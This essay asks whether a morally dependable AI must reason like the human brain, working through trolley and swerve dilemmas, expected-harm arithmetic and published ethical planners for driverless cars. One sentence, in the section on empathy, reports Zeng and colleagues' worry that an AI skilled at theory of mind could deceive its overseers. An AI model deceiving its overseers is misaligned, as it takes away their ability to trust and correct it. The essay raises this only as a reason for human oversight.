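# Must a morally dependable AI reason like the human brain? The case of the driverless car that has to swerve

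## What does it mean to say that a moral AI must reason like the human brain?

A driverless car rounds a bend in a narrow street and cannot brake in time to avoid three people standing in its lane. If it stays on course, it will hit all three. If it swerves, it will hit a man on the pavement who was otherwise in no danger. This is a swerve dilemma, a situation in which the car cannot stop in time and will harm someone whichever way it goes. A computer program determines whether the car swerves, and people wrote that program long before the car reached the bend.

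Researchers in machine ethics, the study of how to get machines to act acceptably towards people, often use such cases to ask what a program would need before people could trust it to handle them. One answer is that the program would have to make its choices as the human brain does. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, hold a strong version of this view. Developers commonly teach values to a language model by having people rate its answers, then training it towards the answers they prefer. Zeng and colleagues think this method can never produce a "real moral AI". They believe a moral machine needs a sense of self, the ability to work out what others think and want (theory of mind) and the ability to share what others feel (affective empathy). They trace human morality to the care that mammals give their young, and they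 want AI to have motives with a similar origin.

Kurshan (2023), in *From Pursuit of the Universal AGI Architecture to Systematic Approach*, starts from the brain's wiring instead. Kurshan reviews the regions that are active when people make moral decisions and concludes that human morality will be "nearly impossible to approximate" for an AI that doesn't also approximate the layered system that produces it. Yet in the abstract, Kurshan promises a safe design "without replicating or resembling the human brain". The two statements are consistent only if an AI can approximate the brain's complexity without resembling the brain, so it matters a good deal what kind of likeness the claim requires.

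### Where the dilemma comes from

The swerve dilemma comes from the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments about whether one may kill one person to save several from a runaway tram. The British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced it in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). She imagined a runaway tram whose driver can only choose between two narrow tracks, with five workmen on one and a single workman on the other. Whoever is on the track he chooses will die. She compared the driver with a judge facing rioters who hold five hostages and demand a culprit for a crime. The judge does not know who did it, and can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and sending him to the gallows. Foot asked why most people say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, but are appalled at the idea of the judge framing an innocent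 man, when both would be trading one life for five.

Foot first considered the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic ethics that sometimes permits a person to cause, as a foreseen side effect, a harm that it would be wrong to aim at. The tram driver does not aim at anyone's death and would have no reason to kill the man on the track if he escaped, whereas the judge's plan fails unless the innocent man dies. Foot had once found this conclusive, but she came to prefer another explanation. People have a strict duty not to injure others and, in general, a weaker duty to help them. The driver will injure someone on either track, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge would be injuring one man to help five, which the weaker duty does not justify.

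The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson described a case that this explanation does not fit. In *The Trolley Problem* (1985), the driver has fainted, and a bystander next to a switch can either let five people die or kill one by throwing the switch. Foot's reasoning implies that the bystander should leave the switch alone, but Thomson thought it permissible to throw it. She then moved the bystander to a footbridge above the track, next to a very fat man whose body would stop the trolley if someone shoved him over the railing. Everybody she asked said that shoving him would be wrong, though it would also save five people by killing one. Thomson argued that the bystander at the switch turns a threat already heading for five people onto one, by means that do not in themselves violate that person's rights, whereas toppling a man off a bridge violates his rights even if he lands unhurt.

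Thomson later changed her mind and denied that the bystander may throw the switch. Lillehammer recounts this in *The Trolley Problem*, a later essay collection that shares its title with her article. Some think her original view was right. According to *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, an article on her change of mind, no solution to the puzzle is uncontroversial.

All these philosophers were looking for a principle that would explain why verdicts differ between cases with the same death toll. That is why, as Lillehammer points out, the trolley problem proper needs at least two cases. Ladd (2021), in *Voitures autonomes, dilemmes moraux et éclipse du politique*, goes further and denies that Foot's tram case is strictly a moral dilemma, or that it was ever meant as one. Foot's text partly supports him, since she treated the driver's choice as the easier of her two cases. She also wasn't writing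 instructions for a vehicle, whose software cannot ignore uncertainty about whether someone will die. She remarked that in real life it would hardly ever be certain that the man on the track would die, but she set that uncertainty aside to test the doctrine cleanly.

The trolley literature still matters to the claim about brains because, after more than fifty years, nobody has found a generally accepted rule that explains people's verdicts on these cases. The verdicts plainly depend on something other than the number of deaths. Programmers cannot write down a rule that nobody can state, so one might conclude that the only way to get such verdicts from a machine is to build one that works as people do.

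### Dependable is not the same as blameworthy

A morally dependable machine reliably does what is morally acceptable in the situations it will meet, including, hardest of all, those its makers did not foresee. A car that responds well to every pedestrian in its tests but fails when two removal men cross the road behind a mattress is not dependable in this sense. The machine's actions must be acceptable, but they need not be the best possible. Everyone Thomson consulted agreed that the trolley driver may turn the trolley, but only some thought that he must. A machine could take either side of such a disagreement and still be dependable.

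Being morally dependable is different from being a moral agent, which acts on its own account and can fairly be praised or blamed for what it does. Blind people trust guide dogs to help them cross roads, but we don't hold the dogs morally responsible for mistakes. Brophy (2025) makes the same distinction for AI in *Black Box Deployed*, using a driverless public bus as his example. He assumes that the language model running the bus has no understanding, consciousness or moral agency. He argues that the decision to put it on the road should depend on whether it reliably approximates what a decent human would do, responds to the morally relevant facts, accepts correction and can give people a satisfactory explanation. If the bus does harm, the blame probably lies with designers, companies or regulators.

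*Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) uses the philosopher James Moor's distinction between explicit and full ethical agents. An explicit ethical agent represents morality in some form and uses that representation to make choices, so it can "do ethics" roughly as a chess program plays chess. A full ethical agent also has human traits such as consciousness and free will. The paper claims only explicit ethical agency for machines.

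Arguments about the brain often confuse whether an AI is a moral agent with whether it is morally dependable. If someone shows that an unconscious computer cannot be guilty of anything, they have shown that it is not a moral agent, but it may still steer well at the bend. Being a moral agent also doesn't make someone dependable, as the example of a drunk driver shows.

### Four kinds of likeness

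"Reasoning like the human brain" can mean at least four things.

The least demanding requirement, *same verdicts*, is that the machine choose what people would choose. The car meets it if it swerves exactly when people think it should.

Under *same process*, the machine must reach its verdict by the steps a person would take. At the bend, the software would have to give weight to the fact that the man on the pavement was safe until the car turned towards him, and do so the way a human mind does. Psychologists disagree about what steps people take. According to dual-process theory, one prominent account, people have a fast emotional process and a slow deliberate one, which can favour different verdicts.

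*Same feelings* further requires that the car's computer feel something like dread at the thought of hitting the three people or the one, and that this dread affect the steering.

*Same architecture* is the strongest demand, and would require the computer's parts and connections to follow the brain's. The car might need, for instance, a component that performs the function of the amygdala, a region central to emotion, linked to other components that compare the value of the options.

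A machine could meet the first of these demands and none of the others. *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, describes such a machine, though its subject is intelligence rather than ethics. Programmers list every sensible conversation that two parties could type in an hour, which would make an absurdly long but finite list. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins with whatever the two sides have typed so far, and prints the next line. It answers anything sensibly, yet Block said it had "the intelligence of a toaster". He argued that the same method would work for anything sense organs can register, because rounding those readings finely enough also produces a finite list. So one can imagine a car with a table of every possible scene on the road and the choice that a panel of people made for each. The car would reach the same verdicts as the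 panel but have nothing else in common with them.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, disputes his conclusion that the machine's inner workings disqualify it, arguing that its lack of intelligence shows in its linguistic behaviour. For the car, it matters more that nobody could ever fill in the table. Engineers can collect human answers for only some scenes, so the system must have some way to generalise to the others. If the process inside a machine matters to its dependability, it matters for this generalisation. The same distinction between answers and the process that produces them separates moral performance (giving morally appropriate answers) from moral competence (giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate).

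An AI could also have something like the human process without the feelings. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) proposes agents with a separate unit that uses a learned set of moral reasons to infer what the agent is obliged to do. The design then keeps the agent's behaviour in line with those obligations. A car built this way would act on reasons, somewhat like a person thinking a case through, but would feel nothing. Whether this counts as the same process depends on how detailed the comparison is. It resembles human deliberation as set out in an argument, but probably looks much less like what happens in a driver's head in the last second before a crash.

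Finally, a being might have feelings without having a brain-like architecture. Block also imagined Martians who trade with humans, write for their journals and enjoy their films, but whose psychological mechanisms turn out to be quite different. He thought that denying them intelligence for that reason would be "crude human chauvinism". The story can be extended to a Martian who is horrified at running over a child and whose nervous system is nothing like a human one. Philosophers dispute whether a computer could have such feelings, but requiring an AI to have feelings would still be different from requiring it to have a brain-like architecture.

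### Necessary, helpful or sufficient

One could argue that each of the four likenesses is necessary, sufficient or merely helpful for moral dependability. A likeness is necessary if no machine could be morally dependable without it, and sufficient if any machine with it would be. A merely helpful likeness makes a machine more likely to be dependable, but a machine could also become dependable in other ways.

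Writers on empathy make claims of different strengths. Zeng and colleagues treat it as essential. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) makes a milder prediction, that empathy together with social intelligence would improve the moral reasoning of conscious artificial agents. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) warns that empathy alone guarantees neither benevolence nor safety. However, this last paper uses the word in a different sense, in which an agent is capable of empathy if it has beliefs about another's mental state, as a con artist does. Zeng and colleagues themselves recognise that an AI that is good at theory of mind could use it to deceive its overseers, so they want human oversight as well. Even for them, then, the human-like capacities are not sufficient. Having the same architecture as the human brain would not be sufficient by itself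 either, since reckless drivers have human brains.

Kurshan makes a strong claim and a weaker one within a few pages. The strong claim is that approximating human morality without the brain's complexity is "nearly impossible". The weaker one is that partial approximations "may help to varying degrees" and that full alignment may require human-like general intelligence first. The weaker claim is much easier to defend.

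The necessity can be conceptual or practical. The conceptual claim is that feelings or consciousness are part of what "moral" means, so an unfeeling moral machine is a contradiction in terms. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) rejects this claim with a comparison to AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at the board game Go. AlphaGo picks the move with the highest calculated chance of winning and needs no human-style insight to do it. Similarly, the paper argues, nothing in the concept of a moral AI requires human mental states. The comparison seems fair as a point about concepts, but it doesn't address the practical claim that engineers will find no other way to build a moral AI. Go has an agreed way of telling who won, whereas moral dilemmas, as Kurshan observes, have no universally accepted right answer to train on.

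If a machine only has to be dependable, the relevant kind of necessity is practical, and evidence can bear on it. For each demand, the table lists the type of finding that should influence a reader's view.

| Demand | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdicts | Where machines depart from human verdicts, people still find the machine's choice wrong after reflection | Human verdicts contradict one another, or shift with details that nobody thinks relevant |
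| Same process | Machines that match people on familiar cases by another route fail on unfamiliar ones, and more human-like machines do not | A machine that works by another route holds up on unfamiliar cases |
| Same feelings | People who know the rules but lack the feelings act badly, and nothing else makes up for the lack | A machine without feelings acts acceptably across the whole range of cases |
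| Same architecture | Other designs keep failing to supply the functions that moral choice needs, and brain-like designs supply them | A system with a quite different structure supplies those functions |

Some theorists reject even the first row. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) describes moral problems by their breadth (how many beings count) and their depth (how much inference it takes to work out how those beings affect one another). Any agent with limited resources has to trade one against the other. On this account, aligning a machine depends on how much capacity it has for moral reasoning and where it uses that capacity, rather than on directly imitating human judgements. A machine with more capacity than a person might then be right to disagree with that person.

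The two columns are not equally strong. If even one dependable machine lacks a feature, that feature is not necessary, but however many machines without it fail, the next one might still work. It is hard to be sure that a machine is dependable, though, because dependability covers situations that nobody foresaw and so nobody tested.

Kurshan cites studies in which the footbridge case engages emotional circuits more than the switch case does. These studies are evidence about how people reach their verdicts. They give some reason to think that a machine with the same verdicts must respond to whatever people's emotions respond to, such as the difference between pushing a man and throwing a switch. Showing that the machine also needs emotions of its own, or an amygdala, would take a further argument that human brain scans can't provide.

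## How is the swerve dilemma put to a driving computer?

In the 2010s, writers on ethics replaced Foot's tram with a car. *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (Nyholm and Smids, 2016) quotes Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who had already asked in 2009 whether driverless trains would make trolley cases one of the first problems for artificial morality. But a train can only change speed, whereas a car can also steer.

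When he wrote *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Goodall (2014) knew of no published research on how a highly automated car should crash. He argued that better technology would not eliminate the question. A car with perfect sensors can still be hemmed in by traffic at a red light when a distracted lorry driver comes up behind it. If the car cannot avoid a crash, its software may still be able to choose between different ways of crashing.

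The philosopher Patrick Lin makes the link to the trolley problem explicit in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (2016). He imagines someone driving an autonomous car by hand and about to run over five pedestrians. The crash-avoidance system takes over and swerves in the only direction it can, killing a pedestrian standing there. Lin suggests that if the system had not intervened, the manufacturer would perhaps only have let five people die, but because it did, the manufacturer is responsible for killing someone.

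In June 2016 *Science* published a survey on the dilemma by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues, with a commentary, *Our Driverless Dilemma*, by the psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene. *Trolley problem, again* (2016), a Panda's Thumb blog post on the two articles, quotes Greene's prediction that people would criticise manufacturers for being willing to kill their own passengers if their cars minimised deaths, and for devaluing other people's lives if their cars put passengers first. Science News quotes another passage, in which Greene says that people must make their own values clear and consistent before they can put them into machines.

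Some specialists were already tired of the subject. A January 2015 post for Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, described "who to kill" as the question its writer had heard most in late 2014. An influential working group had briefly listed the trolley problem among the most significant barriers to fully automated vehicles. The post argued that such dilemmas were relevant but overhyped, given that tens of thousands of people die on American roads every year.

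### The standard cases

In many published cases, either the car's occupants or people outside it will be harmed. The Uehiro Centre's *The Tunnel Problem* describes one such case, by the philosopher Jason Millar, in which a child wanders into a single-lane road at the mouth of a tunnel. The car can hit the child or swerve into the tunnel wall and kill its driver. Bonnefon and colleagues use five pedestrians instead of a child.

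In Lin's version, a car driving beside a cliff meets a school bus carrying 28 children, which has come round a bend partly in the car's lane. A collision would involve 30 people, including the bus driver and the car's one occupant. If each had a one-in-three chance of dying, the expected toll would be 10 deaths, compared with one if the car drove off the cliff. Going by expected deaths alone, the car should drive off the cliff whenever the average risk of dying in the collision is above one in 30. If the car were instead about to hit another car with five people in it, and each of the six people involved had a one-in-ten chance of dying, the expected toll would be 0.6 deaths and the car should stay on the road.

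In other cases, the car must choose between pedestrians. The one closest to Foot's tram appears in PBS's *Can Autonomous Cars Learn to be Moral?*, where a car can hit five people in the road or swerve and kill one on the pavement. Lin describes a harder case, in which the car can swerve left into an eight-year-old girl or right into an 80-year-old grandmother, and will kill both if it doesn't swerve. Since either swerve kills one person, the software could choose only by age or at random. Lin points out that the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, commits its members not to discriminate by age.

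Nyholm and Smids put the larger group inside the car. A heavy lorry veers towards a car with five passengers, who will die unless the car swerves onto the pavement and kills an elderly pedestrian. A car programmed to protect its passengers first and one programmed to minimise deaths would both swerve here, but they would act differently at Lin's cliff. To find out which principle someone holds, a researcher therefore has to vary the number of people at risk independently of whether they are inside the car.

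Goodall and Lin also describe a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. The rider with the helmet is more likely to survive, so a car that minimises harm will steer toward the rider who took more care. Lin adds that some riders might then ride without helmets.

### From a story to a calculation

People can follow general advice about how to behave, but "for machines we need algorithms" (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017, *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*). The programmer has to turn the dilemma into a decision problem, starting with a list of the actions open to the car, of which there may be more than two. In a case that Goodall adapted from a 2012 *New Yorker* blog post, a car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash; hit the bus head-on, which would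 be a moderate crash; or try to squeeze past, which avoids a crash if the bus driver corrects course and causes a severe one if not.

For each action, the software then needs the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, uses the standard model from decision theory, which separates the actions the car can choose, such as braking, from the states of the world it can only estimate, such as whether a pedestrian will step into the road. Each combination of an action and a state of the world gives one outcome.

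The programmer must also give every outcome a number for how bad it is, and choose a rule that turns all these numbers into an action. Goodall's simple version multiplies the severity of each outcome by its probability, given the action, and adds up the results:

expected harm of an action = sum of (probability of each outcome × severity of that outcome)

He considers the probabilities the hardest part technically. The severities are the hardest part morally, in his view, because death, injury and property damage all have to go on one scale. If that scale used insurers' estimates in dollars, for example, a car that had to hit one of two others would hit the cheaper one.

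An invented case shows how the sum works. A car's sensors report two pedestrians in its lane, too close for it to stop. There is a 0.2 chance that the sensors are wrong and the road is empty. If the pedestrians are there and the car brakes without swerving, each has a 0.15 chance of dying. If the car swerves towards the pavement instead, it will miss them, but its passenger has a 0.10 chance of dying. There is also a 0.25 chance that a bystander is standing where the sensors can't detect anyone, and that person would have a 0.5 chance of dying. For simplicity, the example counts only deaths as harm and assumes that braking poses no risk to the passenger.

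- Braking: 0.8 × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.24 expected deaths
- Swerving: 0.10 + (0.25 × 0.5) = 0.225 expected deaths

Swerving comes out slightly better. But if the chance of a sensor error is 0.3, the expected deaths from braking fall to 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.21, and the car should brake. The two actions tie when the chance of error is 0.25. The value of a life is the same throughout, so the car's choice changes with an engineer's estimate of how often the sensors detect people who aren't there.

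### Four rules for the same street

The car could follow a rule of protecting its passenger instead of minimising expected harm. It would then brake whatever the pedestrians' chances, since braking is harmless to the passenger and swerving is not. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to favour this rule. Goodall worried that a manufacturer could hide it in a neural network, where nobody would find it without analysing crash trends over a long period.

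A third rule is never to redirect harm onto someone who is not already at risk. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends a version of this rule, that the car should not swerve to avoid a person or vehicle in its path unless it can do so without imposing risks on others. He argues that this holds even if one ought to divert the trolley in the standard case. In the invented case the car brakes, because if it swerved there would be a 0.125 chance that a bystander was there and died. Read strictly, though, the rule would forbid almost every swerve, because there is nearly always some chance that somebody is out of sight. A programmer would have to decide how small a chance to ignore.

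The simplest rule is to stay in lane and brake, however many people are at risk. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory* uses data on how vehicles handle to argue that a real car's best response to all such cases is its best emergency stop, so the dilemma never arises. Lin disagrees that braking is always safest, citing wet roads and drivers who follow too closely.

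The table applies the four rules to the invented case and three variations. In the last two variations, the chance of a sensor error is 0.2 again. Swerving endangers only the passenger if the pavement is certainly empty, and nobody if there is a clear lane next to the car. Where the rule against redirecting harm allows both actions, the car takes the one with less expected harm.

| Rule | Original case | Sensor error 0.3 | Empty pavement | Clear lane |
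|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise expected harm | Swerve | Brake | Swerve | Swerve |
| Protect the passenger | Brake | Brake | Brake | Either |
| Never redirect harm | Brake | Brake | Swerve only if the passenger counts as already at risk | Swerve |
| Stay in lane and brake | Brake | Brake | Brake | Brake |

In the original case, three of the rules make the car brake, so an observer could not tell which of them it was following. When there is a clear lane, a rule against all swerving makes the car accept 0.24 expected deaths that it could have avoided without harming anyone. When the pavement is empty, what the rule against redirecting harm requires depends on the passenger's status. One could argue that passengers accept some risk when they get into a car, or that this passenger was safe until the software turned the wheel.

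Keeling describes another rule, from the philosopher Derek Leben, in which the car compares the survival chances of the worst-off person under each action. If the car brakes, each pedestrian has a 0.88 chance of survival, allowing for the possible sensor error. If it swerves, the possible bystander has a 0.875 chance. So the car brakes, even though swerving has the lower expected death toll. Keeling doubts that a real car could apply this rule, since it may not know how many people are involved, let alone how likely each is to survive.

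### What the story leaves out

Readers of a trolley story know exactly who will die. Nyholm and Smids list what would be uncertain in their lorry case. The lorry may have a load of unknown weight. Its driver may steer back into lane, or brake half a second before the impact. The passengers' chances depend on their age and health and on whether they are wearing seat belts, and the pedestrian might jump clear. These uncertainties can change the moral verdict as well as the arithmetic. Many people would object to swerving if it were certain to kill the pedestrian, but Nyholm and Smids think many would accept a 1% risk to him to save five passengers. They also mention a 10% risk, but don't say how much risk would be too much.

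The story also starts too late, when the car has only bad options and its speed has already been set. Once the brakes engage, a car slowing at 7 metres per second squared needs about 13.8 metres to stop from 50 km/h, but only about 8.8 metres from 40 km/h. If two pedestrians are 12 metres ahead at that moment, the slower car stops in time and the faster one hits them at about 18 km/h. A driver who slowed down before a blind bend would not have to choose between the pedestrians and the bystander.

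The faster car is in what roboticists call an "inevitable collision state", from which a robot will hit something whatever it does next. Goodall cites work on these states by Thierry Fraichard and Hajime Asama. A robot can check its planned path to make sure that it never enters one. On public roads this check can't guarantee safety, because other drivers, pedestrians and animals behave unpredictably, but it means that much of the moral decision-making happens before the emergency. Keeling reports a related argument by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich that a car going slowly enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to face a dilemma, while a car going too fast to avoid one is unlikely to have enough control to choose its victim.

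The law is missing from the story too. Nyholm and Smids quote the philosopher Allen Wood, who says the law would strictly forbid bystanders to touch the switch and would hold them criminally responsible for any resulting death. Road users also have legal duties to one another. Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, considers whether a car should expose its passengers to a small risk to spare other road users an equal or greater one. The invented car does this to its passenger when it swerves. Lin adds that Germany's constitution begins with human dignity and the right to life, and he finds it hard to see how German law could let a company sell a car that chose between the girl and the grandmother.

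### A reaction and a policy

Nyholm and Smids argue that these omissions make the trolley problem a poor guide to programming cars. Their first objection is that the trolley problem has one person decide on the spot, knowing only a handful of facts. The people who settle a car's crash behaviour include engineers, lawyers, manufacturers and ordinary citizens, who have time to negotiate and consider anything they think relevant. At the bend, the car only carries out what they decided. On this view, a human driver who suddenly has to choose between one person and five is closer to the bystander at the switch than a programmer is.

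A manufacturer cannot avoid the dilemma by declining to write a crash rule. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* points out that a car will react somehow in an unavoidable accident, and that without a crash rule, the general design of its driving controls will determine how.

The difference between an act and a policy shows up when many cars run the same software. Suppose a fleet meets the invented case 1,000 times. If the cars always brake, about 240 people will die, and if they always swerve, about 225. We could hardly expect a driver facing the case once to care about a difference of 0.015 deaths, but a manufacturer that chooses braking should expect 15 more people to die. The manufacturer would also be choosing who dies, because braking kills only pedestrians in the road, while swerving kills about 100 passengers and 125 bystanders. In about 200 of the 1,000 cases the road is empty,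 and cars that always swerve will kill about 45 people in those cases, when braking would have killed no one.

Lin thinks programmers lack an excuse that drivers have, because programmers have time to plan. A driver who is startled by an animal and oversteers into oncoming traffic will probably not face prosecution, because the reaction involved no malice or forethought. Stanford CIS's *Should a driverless car kill the kid or the retiree?* quotes Lin as saying that premeditation is the difference between manslaughter and murder.

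Lin illustrates the danger with a harmless-sounding rule that a car should move out of the way of rear-end collisions whenever it safely can. In his example, the car is waiting at a junction while children cross in front of it, and a pickup truck comes up fast from behind. The car turns right, which spares its passenger a minor injury such as whiplash, but the truck then hits the children. Lin says one could call this premeditated homicide if the programmer foresaw it, and gross negligence if not.

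Both labels seem too harsh. Highway engineers who set a speed limit know that some people will die at that speed, and nobody calls them murderers. People can fairly ask whether the rule was reasonable, whether anyone checked it against cases like the children at the junction, and whether the company changed it once the fault came to light. These questions make little sense for a driver with a second to react. Nyholm and Smids mention in a footnote the related possibility that minimising expected deaths may be better as an aim for people planning in advance than as a standard for judging a driver after an emergency.

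### Keeling's defence of trolley cases

Keeling argues that trolley cases are relevant, though he accepts that real crashes are uncertain and that real cars may never face such a case. He compares the cases to the ideal gas law, which describes a gas whose particles take up no space. No such gas exists, but chemists still learn a good deal about real gases from the law. Trolley cases are similarly artificial so that one can change a single feature and see whether the moral verdict changes.

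In one of Keeling's examples, a motorcyclist is skidding across the road towards a crowd on the pavement. If a driverless car brakes, the motorcyclist will hit the crowd and kill people. If it accelerates into him, it will kill him but deflect the skid, leaving the crowd unharmed. A car whose only goal was to minimise harm would have to ram him. Keeling assumes that the car is permitted to brake, and concludes that something besides the amount of harm matters, probably the difference between doing harm and allowing it. This won't persuade a reader who thinks the car should ram the motorcyclist, but it does show them what minimising harm can require.

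Keeling uses the formal model to reply on risk. Calculating an expected value requires probabilities and a measure of how good or bad each outcome is. Nyholm and Smids are right that trolley cases give no information about probabilities, but the cases help to settle what the measure should include, and programmers need that measure whether or not outcomes are certain. Keeling defines an outcome broadly enough to include how it came about, so a death the car causes can count as worse than one it allows.

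In the invented case, if the bystander's death counts the same as anyone else's, swerving has the lower expected harm, at 0.225 against 0.24 for braking. If it counts 1.12 times as much, because the car would be turning a danger onto someone who was safe, the two actions tie. With any greater weight, the car should brake. So even a slight moral preference against redirecting harm would overturn the harm-minimising choice.

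Some philosophers have written algorithms that take a trolley case as input and return the permitted actions. Keeling agrees with the critics that cars could not use them, but he distinguishes a procedure for making decisions from an account of what makes a decision right. Trolley cases can contribute to the account, which engineers, philosophers and others would then use when they design the car. The car's computer would not need to go through the philosophers' reasoning on the road.

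This answers the charge of irrelevance, but much of Nyholm and Smids's point about risk still stands. In a standard expected-value sum, a 1% risk of death for each of 100 bystanders counts the same as certain death for one. Many people who would refuse to kill one bystander for certain might accept spreading the risk. If they are right, the weight given to redirecting harm in a trolley case, where the death is certain, may be too heavy for a case where the risk is small. The trolley problem gives programmers a reason to count the redirection of harm against swerving. But the bystander in the invented case faces a 12.5% risk, and to decide how heavily to count it, programmers would need to know what people think about risks of that size.

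## What do real driverless cars do when a crash is coming?

A driverless car's motion planner is the part of its software that repeatedly chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. Companies keep most details of their planners private, but university groups publish theirs, sometimes with the code. In the published designs below, the planner runs the same cycle when a crash is coming as when the car is following a bus, with no special moral routine.

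### One planning cycle

Suppose a driverless car approaches a cyclist from behind on a two-lane road while another car is coming the other way. The software goes through roughly five steps in each cycle.

1. **Sense.** Cameras, radar and laser scanners measure the surroundings. The software turns the measurements into a list of objects with positions and speeds, such as a cyclist 20 metres ahead and a car 90 metres away in the other lane.
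2. **Predict.** The software estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. The estimate is a spread of probabilities, because the cyclist will probably ride straight on but might swing out around a pothole.
3. **Generate candidate paths.** The car could stay behind the cyclist, pass close by, pass with more room or brake hard. A planner may compare a large number of such paths, each with its own speeds.
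4. **Score them.** A formula called a cost function gives each path a number, which goes up with the risk of a collision, with delay and with jerky driving.
5. **Act.** The car starts along the path with the lowest cost. It follows only the first fraction of a second of that path before the cycle starts again with new measurements.

Because of the last step, the car is never committed to a swerve as Thomson's bystander is after throwing the switch. If the cyclist swings out, the next cycle starts from a new prediction and may give a different path. The swerve is a series of small adjustments, though it looks like one decision from the pavement.

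An error in the early steps can make the scoring useless. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the official accident report. The car's sensors detected the pedestrian about six seconds before the collision, but the software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. The later steps so never produced a reasonable way of avoiding her, and a better principle about whose life to save would not have helped.

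### Moral weights in a cost function

None of the five steps involves reasoning about right and wrong, but the fourth needs moral weights. To add up risk and delay, a programmer has to decide how many seconds of delay are worth a given reduction in the risk to the cyclist. That choice also affects how fast the car goes past a school. A programmer who leaves other people's risks out of the formula gives those risks a weight of zero, perhaps without noticing.

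*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, made these weights explicit. Its planner calculates a risk for every road user on every candidate path. The risk is essentially Goodall's expected harm, with harm on a scale from 0 to 1. The team estimated harm from American crash records, using the speeds and masses of the two parties, the angle between them and the point of impact. Because the formula accounts for mass, when a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian, it assigns about 95% of the change in speed to the pedestrian and 5% to the car. The team left out property damage and personal characteristics such as age and gender.

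The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a group of cyclists would exceed it, the car has to stay behind them, however long that takes. When every available path exceeds the limit, the planner compares the paths by risk alone, without considering comfort or travel time.

The risk part of the cost function has four terms:

risk cost = (w₁ × average risk) + (w₂ × inequality of risk) + (w₃ × worst possible harm) − (w₁ × responsibility discount)

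The first term favours the path with the lowest total risk. The second penalises differences between people's risks, and the third penalises the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is. The fourth reduces the weight of risks people have brought on themselves. The programmer chooses the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃.

Some invented figures for the cyclist show what the first two weights do. Risks are in expected serious injuries per 100 million passes. The last column is the planner's measure of inequality, which is the average difference in risk between any two people.

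| Path | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Average risk | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 1 | 6 | 1 | 2.67 | 3.33 |
| Pass near the centre line | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3.33 | 1.33 |

If only average risk counts, the car passes close to the cyclist. If average risk and inequality have equal weight and the other terms make no difference, the close pass scores 6.00 and the wide pass 4.67, so the car takes the wide pass, which has the lower score. The switch happens when inequality has a third of the weight of average risk. The wide pass is fairer to the cyclist, but it leads to two more injuries in every 100 million passes, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is worth it. The planner's choice depends on the weight that someone entered.

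The responsibility discount is the most contentious term. The planner calculates where each road user could go, both physically and within traffic law. If a collision would happen outside that area because someone broke a rule, the planner reduces the weight of that person's risk, though never to zero. It also slightly discounts the risk to drivers of motor vehicles, however they behave, because heavy vehicles bring more danger to the road. One purpose of the discount is to discourage people from stepping out in front of driverless cars because they know the cars will stop. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that the software can't tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life. Children are a more common difficulty. On a strict reading of the rules, a nine-year-old who runs into the road away from a crossing is responsible for the danger, and a planner that ignores age would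 discount her risk as it would an adult's.

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with two others in 2,000 simulated scenarios. The "selfish" planner minimised only the car's own risk, and the "standard" one took no account of risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the ethical one put much less risk on other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists. In the simulated crashes, however, total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was about the same under both planners, which the team attributed to imperfect risk estimates and the small number of crashes. The team left the responsibility discount out of the test because the other vehicles followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car.

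The test weighted all the principles equally. The team did not recommend equal weights for real cars, and thought that road users should settle the weights by social consensus. They also pointed out that human drivers act mainly on instinct in such situations and don't calculate risks like this. So the planner might make decisions that people accept, but it doesn't make them the way people do.

### Risk from another driver's point of view

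Geisslinger's planner calculates everyone's risk from the information available to the car. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that other road users may know much less. Suppose a driverless car overtakes through a slower car's blind spot and pulls in ahead of it. The manoeuvre may be safe according to the driverless car's sensor readings, but the people in the slower car see a vehicle appear suddenly in front of them, and their driver might react badly.

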